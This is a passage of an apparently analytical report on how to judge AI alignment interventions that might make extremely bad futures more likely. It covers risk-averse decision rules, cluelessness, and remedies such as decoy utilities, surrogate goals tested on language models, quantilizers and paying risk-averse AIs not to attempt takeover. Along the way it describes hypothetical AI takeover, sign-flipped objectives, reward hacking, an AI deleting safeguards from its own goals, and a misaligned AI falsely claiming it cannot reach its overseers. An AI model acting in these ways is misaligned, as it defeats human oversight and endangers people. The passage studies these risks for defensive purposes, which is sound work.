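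Pettigrew does not advise anyone to hasten extinction. In the 2022 paper, he writes that he doesn't know what overall conclusion to draw. In the abstract of the version published in *The Monist*, he calls the argument a challenge to longtermism. In Cardiff University's *Choosing a future for humanity* (2021), he told general readers that he does not think we are obliged to hasten our extinction and that the task is to find the flaw in the argument.

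### Whose caution should count?

So far the argument applies only to cautious donors. Pettigrew extends it to everyone with the example of eight roped climbers on a dangerous mountain. They agree about how good the summit would be, how bad a fall would be and how likely each is, but five would go on and three would turn back. Their leader has to decide without consulting them, and Pettigrew thinks she should turn back. He concludes that when a decision could harm other people, we should combine their attitudes to risk and give extra weight to the cautious ones. Since most people are fairly cautious, even a donor who doesn't mind risk might have to choose the Quiet End Foundation.

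He limits this principle in two ways. The most cautious person has no veto, so society may build nuclear power stations even if a few reasonable people would refuse the risk. The principle also doesn't apply when nobody can be harmed, such as when one friend picks a holiday that will be either good or wonderful over one that is sure to be very good.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply with a simpler explanation. The leader should turn back because she must not expose people to serious harm without their consent. This explanation also fits cases that Pettigrew's handles badly. A surgeon may perform a risky operation that is beneficial on average if the patient agrees to it, even without knowing how cautious the patient is. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also see little reason to defer to other people's attitudes to risk if, as Buchak holds, these are personal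 judgments about how to pursue one's goals rather than part of one's interests. They make an exception for elected representatives and legal proxies, which could cover a government deciding on an AI policy, but probably not a foundation or a laboratory.

Future people raise a further difficulty, because our choices affect who will exist and what attitudes they will have. This is a version of the non-identity problem. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh describe someone who can have a child now or ten years later. The earlier child would be equally likely to have a very happy or a very unhappy life and would grow up cautious. The later child would certainly have a satisfactory life but would grow up to love risk. Either choice turns out to be wrong, because the cautious child's attitude favors having waited and the risk-loving child's attitude favors having taken the gamble.

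Pettigrew anticipated part of this problem and suggests that we should reject a gamble if every population that might exist would reject it. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that so many different populations would all be cautious. There seems to be even more reason for doubt with AI, since designers could presumably make digital minds as cautious or reckless as they liked.

Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, finds a deeper problem in how Pettigrew combines people's attitudes to risk. Mogensen's 2022 working paper of the same title gives the simplest illustration. Two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, each have a welfare of 5. A coin toss would give one of them 11 and the other 0. Both have the risk function R(x) = x², so each values the toss at 11 × 0.25 = 2.75 and would rather keep the 5. Pettigrew's method applies their shared risk function to total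 welfare. The toss is certain to raise the total from 10 to 11, so his method favors it, even though both people's attitudes to risk would lead them to refuse it.

The obvious repair, calculating each person's risk-weighted value separately and then adding up the results, would forbid the toss even though total welfare is sure to be higher with it. A utilitarian, whom Pettigrew's argument is meant to challenge, therefore couldn't accept it. The repair also fails when it is uncertain who will exist, because a person who is never born has no level of welfare to put into the formula. Counting only people who are certain to exist avoids this problem but leaves out nearly everyone in the distant future. Mogensen also tries ranking possible populations by how their members would fare if that population existed, and then applying Buchak's rule to the ranking. In his example, this method lowers the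 value of a gamble from 6.67 to 4.56 when the only change is that one outcome gains an extra person with a life worth living.

Pettigrew replied in 2023 that we owe people a justification only for the risk function we use, not for each choice we make with it. The theory of what is good determines the utilities and the evidence determines the probabilities, but neither determines how cautious to be. Mogensen answers that if only good outcomes matter morally, nothing requires us to consult other people about how cautious to be. A duty to consult them must come from respect for persons, and it is hard to see how such respect could permit a choice that everyone affected would reject.

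These objections seriously weaken the claim that everybody must be cautious on behalf of future people. They don't affect the argument about cautious donors, so an assessor who finds Buchak's rule attractive still has to address that argument.

### Misery has other remedies

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also argue that even a very cautious donor should not try to hasten extinction. If a donor can lower the probability of the long miserable future by a given amount, moving that probability to the happy or middling futures dominates moving it to extinction, so it is better under every attitude to risk. The donor could, for example, work against permanent totalitarianism or factory farming, which would also help people and animals alive today.

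Hastening extinction might increase the risk of misery, too. The founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement concedes that persuasion won't succeed, because everyone would have to comply, without a single accidental pregnancy. The remaining methods include war, runaway climate change and reckless AI development, any of which could leave survivors in a worse world. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh note that advanced AI might disempower humanity without killing it. The Quiet End Foundation is therefore a poor model for doing nothing about AI alignment, since an alignment failure might be violent and might leave survivors.

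They also show that a useful ability can make an option score worse under Buchak's rule. Suppose there is a 30% chance that civilizations on Earth and a nearby planet will both become dystopias, worth −100 each, and a 70% chance that both will become utopias, worth +100 each. With R(x) = x², a civilization has a value of −2, compared with 0 for an empty planet, so a cautious humanity would rather end its own. It could do so at once, which scores −2, or wait for technology that has an even chance of letting it stop civilization on the other planet as well, which scores −15.5. Waiting scores lower because it adds a middle outcome, in which both planets are empty, that takes more weight from the best outcome than from the worst. The rule is an awkward guide to decisions about technology if it favors extinction because civilization is too risky but counts against gaining the power to prevent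 the same risk elsewhere.

### What carries over to AI

Pettigrew's model raises the chances of happy and miserable futures in the same proportion, but alignment work need not. In the previous section's example, without any intervention, there is a 50% chance of avoiding failure and a 1% chance of a worst future, so worst futures make up 2% of the outcomes that are not failure. An intervention that raised the chances of all those outcomes in proportion would therefore have a diverted share of 2%. The clean intervention has a share of zero and the leaky one has 5%. How an AI technique changes the mix of surviving worlds depends on the near misses, coups and hasty releases discussed earlier, and the mix may not stay the same.

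A small change in how money is spent can settle the choice. In Pettigrew's model, the Happy Future Fund raises the probability of the miserable future by only about one part in 100,000. If the fund cancelled that increase by spending a little of its money on making survival less likely to be miserable, it would dominate doing nothing, and even extreme caution would be no reason to reject it.

Pettigrew replies that the Quiet End Foundation could spend its money the same way. He supposes that both charities make the happy future 2n times as likely, relative to the miserable one, and the middling future n times as likely. At k = 1.5, the Happy Future Fund quickly overtakes the Quiet End Foundation as n grows, but at k = 1.7 it stays behind until n is nearly 5. This matters to somebody choosing between the two charities, but an assessor comparing an alignment technique with its absence has no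 reason to assume that the same improvements would happen anyway.

The long odds in Pettigrew's model also make it a poor guide to AI. Take a small intervention that moves probability from failure only to good and worst futures. If good futures have probability p and worst futures are rare, Buchak's rule with R(x) = xᵏ changes the break-even formula to

λ < pᵏ⁻¹v / (pᵏ⁻¹v + h)

So caution works like a discount on v, and the discount is steep only when a good future is very unlikely. In an article for general readers, Pettigrew imagines a donation that moves three units of probability away from extinction, two to a future with a trillion happy lives and one to a future with a trillion miserable ones. The diverted share is a third, below the expected-value limit of a half when v = h. He says that even slightly cautious people should reject the donation, but the caution needed depends on p,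 the probability of the happy future. A k of 1.06 is enough if p is 1 in 100,000, but k has to exceed about 1.43 if p is 20%.

In the leaky example, good futures start at a probability of 20%, so caution makes the test stricter but doesn't overturn it. Mogensen reports that Buchak thinks it reasonable to care up to about five times as much about the bottom half of outcomes as about the top half. At that limit, R(0.5) = 1/6 and k is about 2.6. The table applies her rule to the leaky intervention.

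| k | Certain gain worth as much as a 50% chance of 100 | The leaky intervention helps if a worst future is less than this many times as bad as a good one is good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 10.9 |
| 1.5 | 35 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 25 | 3.4 |
| 2.6 | 17 | 1.9 |

If a worst future is only as bad as a good one is good, the leaky intervention is acceptable at every degree of caution that Buchak considers reasonable. If it is five times as bad, someone whose degree of caution is k = 1.5 accepts the intervention and someone with k = 2 rejects it. People who agree on every probability and value can therefore still disagree about what to do, because some are more cautious than others.

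However, raising k is a poor way to express a special horror of the worst futures. With R(x) = xᵏ, the rule multiplies the weight of a worst future by at most k, and it also favors interventions that make mediocre results more reliable. At k = 2, Buchak's rule ranks the previous section's muddle above doing nothing, even though the muddle doubles the chance of a worst future, because the muddle raises the chance of doing better than failure from 49% to 77%. An assessor who thinks a hell would be a thousand times as bad as a good future is good should therefore set h at 1,000 rather than rely on a cautious risk function.

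## When the probabilities themselves are in doubt

Every test so far has assumed that the assessor knows how likely each future is and can ignore everything the intervention leaves unchanged. Both assumptions are doubtful. For any estimate of λ, figures ten times higher or lower would still look reasonable, and that uncertainty can leave the assessor with no verdict. Much of the value in the universe may also lie in places humanity will never reach, and uncertainty about how much is there can make a leaky intervention dominate doing nothing.

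### Value that the choice doesn't affect

Suppose an assessor cares about the total value of the universe. That total is the value their choice contributes plus a background, meaning value the choice doesn't affect, such as the value in civilizations too distant to influence. Tarsney shows that uncertainty about the background can still turn an option with a higher expected value into one that dominates.

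His example is a gamble that either saves two lives or causes one death, with equal probability. It is worth half a life on average but doesn't dominate doing nothing, because it may make things worse. Now let the background be uncertain, and pick any total, T:

1. The gamble lifts the total to T or above if the background falls short of T by no more than two lives and the gamble saves two.
2. It drags the total below T if the background reaches T with less than one life to spare and the gamble costs one.
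3. The upward window is two lives wide and the downward window only one. If the background is about equally likely to lie anywhere in that region, the gamble makes the total more likely to reach T.
4. If the same is true for every T, the gamble dominates doing nothing.

For every T, the possible rescue adds at least as much to the chance of reaching T as the possible death takes away, if the background's probability density never changes by more than a factor of two within a span of three lives. Tarsney tries a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and exponentially shrinking tails, with a 95% chance that the background lies within 500 lives of zero. For a T of zero, the possible rescue adds about 0.30 percentage points to the chance of reaching it, and the possible death takes away about 0.15. If the chance of a death stays at 50%, the gamble has a positive expected value once the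 chance of saving two lives is above 25%, and it dominates once that chance is above about 25.2%.

To show why this should change anyone's mind, Tarsney imagines Methuselah, the only sentient being who will ever exist. He can have 100 happy years for certain or a 10% chance of 1,500. He could reasonably take the 100 years because they are guaranteed. But suppose a magic box will afterward add or subtract a random number of years, often thousands. Then neither option guarantees him 100 years, and the gamble gives him a better chance of reaching any given total, including 100.

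Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018) proved a general version in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*. Whenever one option has a higher average than another, some independent background makes it dominant, and no background can do this for an option with a lower average. For example, a coin toss that wins $12 or loses $10 dominates refusing it if the rest of a person's finances vary with a standard deviation of $3,525 and a suitable thick-tailed distribution. An ordinary bell curve doesn't work because its lower tail thins out so fast that taking the bet always makes very low totals more likely.

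The background must also be independent of the choice and its outcome, and the total must be the sum of the two values. Tarsney thinks people who care about total value are in roughly this position. Cosmologists know of no upper limit on the size of the universe, and under one reasonable prior, the probability density of a volume V falls in proportion to V^(−5/3), far more slowly than an exponential.

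### Whether this rescues a leaky intervention

The leaky intervention has a higher expected value than doing nothing if a worst future is less than 10.9 times as bad as a good one is good. The table gives the smallest Laplace background that would make the intervention dominant, measured by its interquartile range (the width of the interval that holds the middle half of the probability). The unit is the value of a good future compared with failure.

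| How many times as bad a worst future is as a good one is good | Smallest interquartile range |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 89 |
| 10.9 or more | None is large enough |

A large background range can settle disagreements about risk. At a multiple of five, someone who followed Buchak's rule with k = 2 rejected the leaky intervention. With a background range of six units, the same person would have to accept it, because the rule respects dominance. In Pettigrew's example of a cautious donor, a background range of about 30% of the value of the long happy future would make giving to the Happy Future Fund dominate keeping the money. But a large background range can't settle disagreements about how bad the worst futures are, because it doesn't change the limit of 10.9.

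The background may not be large enough, however. It is far larger than the stakes of deciding how to spend a thousand dollars, but here one unit is the value of everything a good civilization could do with all the resources it can reach. If life is abundant in distant galaxies, the background may still be far larger than that. But an assessor who is 90% sure that there are no minds elsewhere assigns a 90% probability to a background of exactly zero. The extra chance of a worst future then raises the chance of a total below zero, and a wide spread over the remaining 10% cannot make up for it.

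Rare hells also raise the background range needed for dominance. Suppose 999 in 1,000 worst futures are as bad as a good future is good, and the remaining one is 5,000 times as bad. The worst futures are then about 6 times as bad on average. If every worst future were that bad, a range of about 8.6 units would be enough, but with the rare hell the range must be about 5,600 units. Tarsney found more generally that dominance is harder to get when the outcome depends on small chances of enormous payoffs. He counts this in favor of his approach because it allows people to turn down such gambles.

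Independence is the condition most likely to fail. Suppose there is a 10% chance that near misses usually invert values, and that this is a fact about minds in general, so it holds for every civilization that builds AI if it holds for us. If it is true, half of the probability the leaky intervention averts goes to worst futures; otherwise none does. λ still averages 5%. But if it is true, other civilizations have been producing worst futures too, so the background is terrible in the same cases where the intervention backfires. If a worst future is worth −1, the intervention raises expected value by about 0.10 overall but lowers it by about 0.04 in those cases. If the terrible backgrounds hardly overlap in value with the backgrounds in other cases, the intervention makes very low totals more likely and so doesn't dominate. Uncertainty about which minds are conscious could have the same effect,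 since the answer would change the value of our future and other civilizations' futures together.

### When λ is a range

All this still takes λ as known, although it varied widely in the earlier examples, depending on the assumptions.

An assessor who cannot defend a single figure can use imprecise probabilities, which replace one probability distribution with the set of all distributions the evidence allows. Suppose λ could be anything from 0.1% to 10%. Let h be the badness of a worst future and v the average value of the other rescued futures. The intervention breaks even when h/v equals (1 − λ)/λ, which is 999 if λ is 0.1% and 9 if λ is 10%.

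A natural rule is to prefer an option only if it has the higher expected value under every distribution in the set. Under this rule, the assessor should choose the intervention if h/v is below 9 and do nothing if it is above 999. Between 9 and 999, the rule doesn't settle the choice, and many people who have thought about hells would put h/v in that range.

Averaging the range gives different results depending on which average is used. The arithmetic mean of 0.1% and 10% is 5.05%, which puts the break-even multiple at about 19. The geometric mean, which suits quantities that vary by factors of ten, is 1%, which puts it at 99. If h/v is 50, it is above the first break-even multiple and below the second, so the answer depends on the choice of average, and the evidence doesn't favor either one.

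Having no verdict is also different from having a tie. If the options were tied, any small improvement to one would make it the better choice. But if h/v is 50 and a better technique cuts every estimate of λ by a tenth, the range of break-even multiples becomes roughly 10 to 1,110, and there is still no verdict. The rule allows either choice and doesn't favor doing nothing, whose consequences are just as uncertain. A large background doesn't settle the choice either, because it can make an option dominant only if that option already has the higher average, and at λ = 10% the intervention has the lower one.

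### Is survival good on average?

The break-even formula also depends on v, which some people doubt is positive. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz argue that reducing extinction risk is good in expectation. They expect humanity's descendants to hold values that present people would mostly endorse on reflection, and to have the technology to act on them. They think survival may help even if suffering counts for more than happiness, because our descendants could relieve suffering that already exists in the cosmos, and without them, other beings might colonize space and treat its inhabitants worse. Work to prevent extinction also tends to improve international coordination and reduce lesser catastrophes.

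Part of the case against them concerns values. If enough happiness can outweigh any suffering, a world where vast numbers of people are in torment and even more have lives barely worth living can be better than one where everyone flourishes. Critics who find this intolerable conclude that some suffering cannot be outweighed by any amount of happiness. If they are right, even a mostly happy future could be bad overall.

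Their other objections are about forecasts. Someone in 1921 who trusted moral progress to keep human-caused suffering from growing would have failed to foresee factory farming, and people find it harder to sympathize with artificial minds than with chickens. An excellent future may also need many things to go right together, while a few failures would be enough for a bad one. An opposing argument is that the best and worst possible futures matter most, and that many people would deliberately build an AI to create as much good as possible, while hardly anyone would build one to create as much harm as possible. This is persuasive about what people intend, but SignFlip and MisconfiguredMinds both begin with good intentions.

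Even the critics do not recommend making extinction more likely. They point out that doing so would betray people with other values and discredit the effort to reduce suffering. They would rather work to prevent the worst futures.

Most of this dispute compares human survival with a world in which people have died out but nothing else has changed. After an alignment failure, the AI would probably colonize space itself. Brauner and Grosse-Holz's point about other colonizers therefore matters more in this case, provided that the AI would treat the minds it creates worse than people would treat theirs. Tomasik's nearly equal scores for the two give little reason to assume that.

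### Cluelessness

Some philosophers think the doubt goes deeper than a wide range for λ or v. Cluelessness is the inability to tell whether an act's total consequences, including the most distant, are good or bad on balance. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, argues that anyone who tries to help all sentient beings impartially is in this condition. The argument has three premises:

1. To prefer one act to another on impartial grounds, a person needs reason to expect that an ideal reasoner, able to add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
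2. If a person's grasp of the consequences is coarse enough, they have no such reason, and a best guess would be arbitrary.
3. Our grasp is that coarse, because we describe futures in broad categories such as "misaligned AI takes over" and have never even thought of many of the futures that matter.

In one version of DiGiovanni's worked example, research on AI control lowers the probability that a rogue AI's values prevail by two percentage points. One point goes to benevolent human control, 0.1 to malevolent human control and 0.9 to everything else. The rogue AI's future is worth 0.7, the malevolent one −0.2 and the remainder 0. The research adds 0.0058 to expected value if the benevolent future is worth 2, but subtracts 0.0122 if it is worth only 0.2. With the other figures unchanged, the research helps only if benevolent human control is worth more than 1.42, about twice as much as rule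 by a rogue AI.

The harmful case thus assumes that a rogue AI would use the universe better than benevolent people would. DiGiovanni thinks this is possible because people might turn out to be unusually stubborn about philosophy. Someone who finds this far-fetched can narrow the range considerably. But other versions of the example change sign for more ordinary reasons, such as a small change in how much of the averted probability goes to benevolent control.

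The most obvious objection is that consequences nobody has thought of should cancel out, since they are as likely to be good as bad. DiGiovanni replies that not knowing their direction doesn't imply that they balance exactly. Learning of one new danger, for example, should change one's view of what other consequences remain undiscovered. Another objection is that people choose sensibly in daily life despite unforeseen consequences. The reply is that daily life provides feedback, whereas attempts to improve the far future have a history of discoveries that made seemingly good acts look bad or the reverse, such as the idea that nearly friendly AI might be worse than hostile AI.

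The philosophers Chappell and Mogensen argue that some acts are so clearly better than others that any argument to the contrary must have a false premise. DiGiovanni replies that nobody can directly see which act has better consequences across the cosmos, so confidence about this is only as justified as the reasoning behind it. This reply seems right for most alignment techniques, but it is less convincing for an intervention that halves the risk of takeover and has no known route to a worst future.

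The debate is still open. In August 2026, *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) announced the winners of a competition that drew 76 essays critiquing the argument. Elliott Thornley took first prize, but the judges, who included Mogensen and DiGiovanni, withheld an additional prize of up to $50,000 because no entry had significantly changed their minds. DiGiovanni allows that our cluelessness may not be permanent. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session in July 2026, DiGiovanni thought we are clueless mostly because nobody has yet developed the relevant theory.

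Even if the argument succeeds, it applies only to impartial concern for everything that will ever happen. People still have reasons to act based on honesty, compassion and other values. Someone who sets aside the effects they are clueless about may favor causes that help people soon. Alignment work could be one of them, because a takeover could kill everyone alive now. For someone who reasons this way, λ should count only harms, such as life under a dictatorship, to people whose fate is reasonably predictable.

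### Survival as a way to keep the question open

A common reply to all these doubts is that survival has option value. Survivors can learn which minds suffer, reconsider their values and stop what turns out to be harmful, whereas nobody can reverse an extinction. Some people who give priority to suffering accept this, and hope for a long period of careful reflection before anyone makes irreversible decisions about space.

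Option value can be large. The leaky intervention moves nine percentage points of probability from failure to flawed survival, which has a value of 0.1. If survivors turn half of these futures into good ones, their average value rises to 0.55, and the limit on how bad a worst future can be rises from 10.9 to about 15.

The option to correct mistakes later does less to reduce the danger itself. This report counts a future as a worst future only if it lasts, so one that its inhabitants can correct doesn't count. An assessor should leave correctable disasters out of λ from the start rather than subtract them later. In the disasters that remain, lock-in has made correction impossible, whether the cause is an AI's mistaken idea of happiness, an immortal ruler or a society's indifference to digital minds.

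The survivors must also want to use the option well. Someone who thinks our descendants would knowingly accept a great deal of suffering for the sake of other goods will see little value in giving them time to think. *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* notes that, when probabilities are imprecise, new information can widen the range of estimates instead of narrowing it, and that some people who reason with such probabilities would have to pay to avoid free information. For instance, a good result on a safety test is reassuring if the model is honest and alarming if it is faking. An assessor with no idea which is true may end up less sure than before the test.

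The chance that people can still change course therefore matters more for judging an intervention than the chance that they survive. In the running example, the chance that they can change course without any intervention is at most 49%, the combined probability of flawed survival and a good future. The leaky intervention raises that maximum to 68%. The earlier intervention that froze today's institutions in place made survival just as likely, at 69%. But if institutions are frozen in every case of flawed survival, the chance that anyone can still correct a mistake falls to 18%.

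## Changing the intervention to make the worst futures less likely

The leaky intervention fails the dominance test because it moves a single percentage point of probability to the worst futures. Redesigning the intervention might remove that point, which no choice of decision rule can do. But each known remedy blocks only some of the routes to a worst future, and most make the AI less useful or make another route more likely.

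### Separation from the worst outcomes

Yudkowsky argues on Arbital that even if engineers could write V, humanity's complete utility function, into the first very capable AI, they shouldn't do so if they are not certain that the rest of the design is sound. To steer toward the best worlds, the AI must be able to rank worlds by V, and the bottom of that ranking is a hell. A single error that flips the sign of V could then make the AI steer toward that hell, and an extortionist would know what to threaten. Under his principle of separation, the AI's design should be far from any that would produce a fate worse than death.

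He doesn't ask for the same distance from ordinary catastrophe, because no useful design could have it. An AI powerful enough to save the world could also destroy it if its internal limits failed. Similarly, a calculator that correctly adds 17 and 17 is close in design to one that answers −34, and engineers try to prevent that error. Hells make up a much smaller share of possible outcomes than extinction does, so designers can stay away from every design close to one, in case their reasoning about errors is itself mistaken.

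A decoy seems like an easy way to get that distance. The AI's utility function becomes U = V + W, where W makes some harmless event the worst possible outcome according to U. In Yudkowsky's example, the event is the existence of a piece of paper with a particular long number written on it. If a cosmic ray reverses the sign of U, the AI covers the universe with such papers, which is no worse than covering it with paperclips. Anyone who wanted to extort the AI would threaten to print the papers.

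For this to work, the penalty in W has to grow with the number of papers. Otherwise a reversed AI could print one and use the rest of the universe to minimize V. The error also has to reverse the whole sum. If it reversed only V, the AI would maximize −V + W, so it would avoid the papers and build the hell.

Yudkowsky rejects the decoy for a different reason, because he thinks a self-modifying AI would delete it. Nobody has any use for the papers, so they are likely to be made only because of W, through a sign error or a threat. An AI that wants to avoid the papers would therefore build a successor that doesn't care about them, which would expose V to the same errors and threats again. This means U is not reflectively consistent: an agent with this utility function would choose not to keep it.

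He proposes to fix this by choosing an event that people don't care about but that would happen at least once anyway. Deleting W would not prevent such an event, so the AI has a reason to keep W. But the weights must be chosen carefully. Suppose a good future is worth 100, a hell −100 and the event −1,000. Each percentage point by which the AI lowers the chance of the event is then worth 10, a tenth of a good future, so the AI may neglect people to lower that chance further. The fix works only if a little effort makes the event almost impossible.

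In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Tobias Baumann suggests that the deletion problem may be solvable. The AI could intrinsically value keeping its utility function, though refusing all changes might be harmful if other good reasons for changing it turned up later. He also quotes Stuart Armstrong's neater solution of assigning one excellent outcome a utility of 1, another excellent outcome −1, and everything else 0. Maximizing and minimizing this function both lead to an excellent outcome, under certain assumptions about which mixtures of outcomes are possible. But an AI that could reach neither outcome would be indifferent between a mediocre world and a hellish one.

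Yudkowsky's more fundamental remedy is to avoid giving the AI information about what is worse than death. The first powerful AI would be a task AI, which does limited jobs and avoids all effects on the world except those its operators have approved. It would not need that information, because it would avoid terrible side effects along with all the others. It could still learn from labeled examples if the people labeling them marked death and everything worse simply as "bad". Reversing the sign of its goal would then not single out anything worse than paperclips. For the same reason, Yudkowsky thinks an early AI should not aim to learn human values in general, since any information that identifies V also identifies its minimum.

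This remedy prevents SignFlip and the most damaging threats. It should also prevent MisconfiguredMinds, because an AI that stays within approved limits won't fill galaxies with creatures on its own initiative. The drawbacks are that people must take the initiative in building a good future with the AI's help, and that a would-be dictator could also use an AI that does whatever its operators approve.

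One reader of the Arbital page doubted that an AI could learn what people value without learning what they disvalue. Finding out whether someone values eating a cheeseburger means comparing eating it with not eating it, and finding out whether they disvalue being in pain takes the same kind of comparison. A single label for the bottom of the scale doesn't fully answer this objection, because the AI would still learn that more pain is worse than less among fates better than death, and it could extend that pattern to fates worse than death.

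Another comment pointed out that such an AI would be indifferent if it had to choose between extinction and something worse. It also would not help a severely ill person who begged to die. This is a modest loss as long as people make such decisions themselves. It would matter more if a rival AI ever forced the task AI to choose between extinction and something worse.

### Models that have already read about hell

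Language models learn from human writing, which is full of torture, damnation and villains, so developers can't rely on a model being ignorant of suffering. They could filter the training text, but a model without that knowledge would be useless in medicine, and a very capable model could probably work out what was removed. Developers can still control which distinctions the training signal rewards.

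An accident at OpenAI reversed the objective of a GPT-2 model, which then learned to produce whatever the raters scored lowest. If raters gave death and everything worse the same lowest score, a model reversed in this way would have no reason to prefer making people suffer terribly to killing them, and would do whichever was easier. But the score has to apply to the outcome as a whole. If each terrible event were scored separately and the scores were added up, a reversed AI would keep people alive so that more terrible events could happen to them.

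A decoy might also work better here than in Yudkowsky's thought experiment, at least at first, because the ratings are outside the model, so it can't delete them. Raters could give their lowest scores to some harmless kind of text. If that text is rare, a slightly lower score would have almost no effect. For example, if β (the strength of the penalty for odd language) is 1 and the decoy text is 1,000 times rarer than the text raters most want to avoid, the earlier formula for the GPT-2 bug implies that the decoy's rating has to be 6.9 points lower (the natural logarithm of 1,000) before a reversed model produces both equally often.

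Neither method helps against emergent misalignment, which doesn't depend on a reversed sign. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) lists possible countermeasures for a related problem, including adding synthetic stories about good characters to the pretraining text and intervening on the internal features that correspond to bad characters. These make a cruel character less likely to take over, but the model can still predict how one would behave. For models trained on human text, separation is therefore a matter of degree, and much less than Yudkowsky had in mind.

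### Something harmless to threaten

Surrogate goals are a version of the decoy designed to make threats less harmful. Caspar Oesterheld proposed them in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Baumann named them the following year. In Baumann's example, Alice fears that someone will threaten to kill her, so she makes herself care as much about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimeters across as she does about staying alive. If the plan works, an extortionist threatens to make the sphere instead. Alice may still hand over her money, but if she refuses and the extortionist carries out the threat, she isn't killed.

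Surrogate goals thus limit the harm from threats that someone carries out, and they don't stop extortionists from gaining resources. They also have to meet several conditions:

- The surrogate must be rare in ordinary life, or Alice will waste effort on it.
- It must be unrelated to her real goals, so that one act can't threaten both.
- Its badness should grow with size, so that an extortionist who wants to raise the stakes makes a bigger sphere instead of adding a death threat.
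- It should be about as easy to threaten as the original goal. If it is harder, extortionists lose out and may punish Alice for adopting it, and if it is easier, she invites more threats.

Baumann argues in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the main obstacles are about information. An extortionist may privately know that killing Alice would be easier than making a sphere, and would then still threaten her life. Alice can make the sphere a more tempting target, but that weakens her bargaining position. She also has to convince others that she cares about spheres, although ideally she never acts on this unless someone threatens her. Baumann hopes that people can build AIs whose goals are visible to everyone.

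Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on language models in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. They wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens the user, for instance by offering to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the user's business. In a matching version, the person threatens to burn the $100. The model was supposed to give in to both threats equally often. Only instructing it to do so worked badly. Fine-tuning worked best, closely followed by a three-step method. In that method, the model detects a threat to burn money, translates it into the ordinary threat, and responds to the translation in a fresh context with no mention of surrogate goals.

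The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the model's behavior by about 1% to 5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning. But the models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old, and they could only give in or refuse. The experiments also tested only the target's behavior. The protection depends on the extortionist switching to burning money, and it is not yet known whether one would.

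Developers might also accidentally rule out surrogate goals. The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda gives the example of a company that forbids its AI to change its values without human approval. That is a sensible precaution against misalignment, but if a war between AIs killed everyone, the AI could never get approval to adopt a surrogate goal. The agenda suggests an exception for this case, but that is risky because a misaligned AI could falsely claim that it can't reach its overseers.

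### Choosing a good option instead of the best

The catastrophic AI at the railway junction crashes the trains because it always takes the highest-scoring option, and the one option it scores wrongly is ranked highest. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced a paper in which Jessica Taylor proposed an alternative, called a quantilizer. It starts with a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the actions a competent person might take, and picks at random from the highest-scoring fraction q. Actions in that fraction become 1/q times as likely as they were under the trusted distribution, and the quantilizer never takes the others. Any harm therefore becomes at most 1/q times as likely, even if nobody thought to include it in the score. As *when to use quantilization* explains, Taylor proved that no other method achieves a higher score under the same limit on how much likelier any action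 can become.

Cross and colleagues recommend such designs because their theorems show how small an error is enough to ruin a perfect optimizer's results. Suppose the junction has ten switches, giving 1,024 settings whose values to people are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The AI values every setting correctly except the one that causes the crash, which it ranks first. If the trusted distribution treats all settings as equally likely, a quantilizer gives the following results.

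| Fraction q it chooses from | Chance of a crash | Average value to people |
|---|---|---|
| Only the top setting | 100% | 0 |
| Top 1% | 10% | 0.90 |
| Top 4% | 2% | 0.96 |
| Top 10% | 1% | 0.94 |
| Top 50% | 0.2% | 0.75 |
| All settings | 0.1% | 0.50 |

Making the AI more selective helps at first and then does harm. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that lowering q, which makes a quantilizer more selective, seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning. Developers in a race would be tempted to keep lowering it. A quantilizer also has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers.

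Some practical evidence comes from robots. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes robot-control models that generate 75 candidate actions and use a score to choose between them. Choosing at random, with better odds for higher-scoring actions, raised the rate of safe completion by eight or nine percentage points from 43.8% without steering. Most of that gain disappeared when the odds only slightly favored higher scores, and no single setting was best for every kind of scoring error. The researchers call the method a modest mitigation.

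The guarantee against the worst futures depends on how rarely plans from the trusted distribution lead to them. If ordinary human plans lead to a hell one time in a million, choosing from the top 4% raises the chance to at most 1 in 40,000. But this limit applies to each decision. Four decisions in a row could multiply the chance by 25⁴, or about 390,000, which raises the limit to 39%. The AI could choose between whole plans instead, but nobody has a trusted distribution of plans for running a civilization. If developers used a language model's output, the distribution would include whatever villains in the training text might do.

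### AIs that would rather have a small sure payment

Forethought's proposal doesn't require an AI to share human values at all. It suggests training AIs to be averse to risk in money, computing power and other resources, so that a misaligned AI would accept a wage instead of gambling on a takeover. The recommended utility function is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets how quickly extra money loses its value. Suppose α is 0.01 and an AI has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, with nothing if it fails. If it is only 51% sure that people will pay what they promise, an offer of $394 is enough to make it cooperate. Spread over time, that is about ten cents a day. An AI that didn't mind risk would demand most of the universe.

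This reduces the chance of failure without bringing the AI's values any closer to V, so it should add little to the chance of a near miss. It offers less protection against a dictator, who can also pay wages. Forethought expects risk-averse AIs to be hard for outsiders to bribe, since they care more about whether an offer is credible than how large it is, but this also makes them loyal to any employer with a good record of paying.

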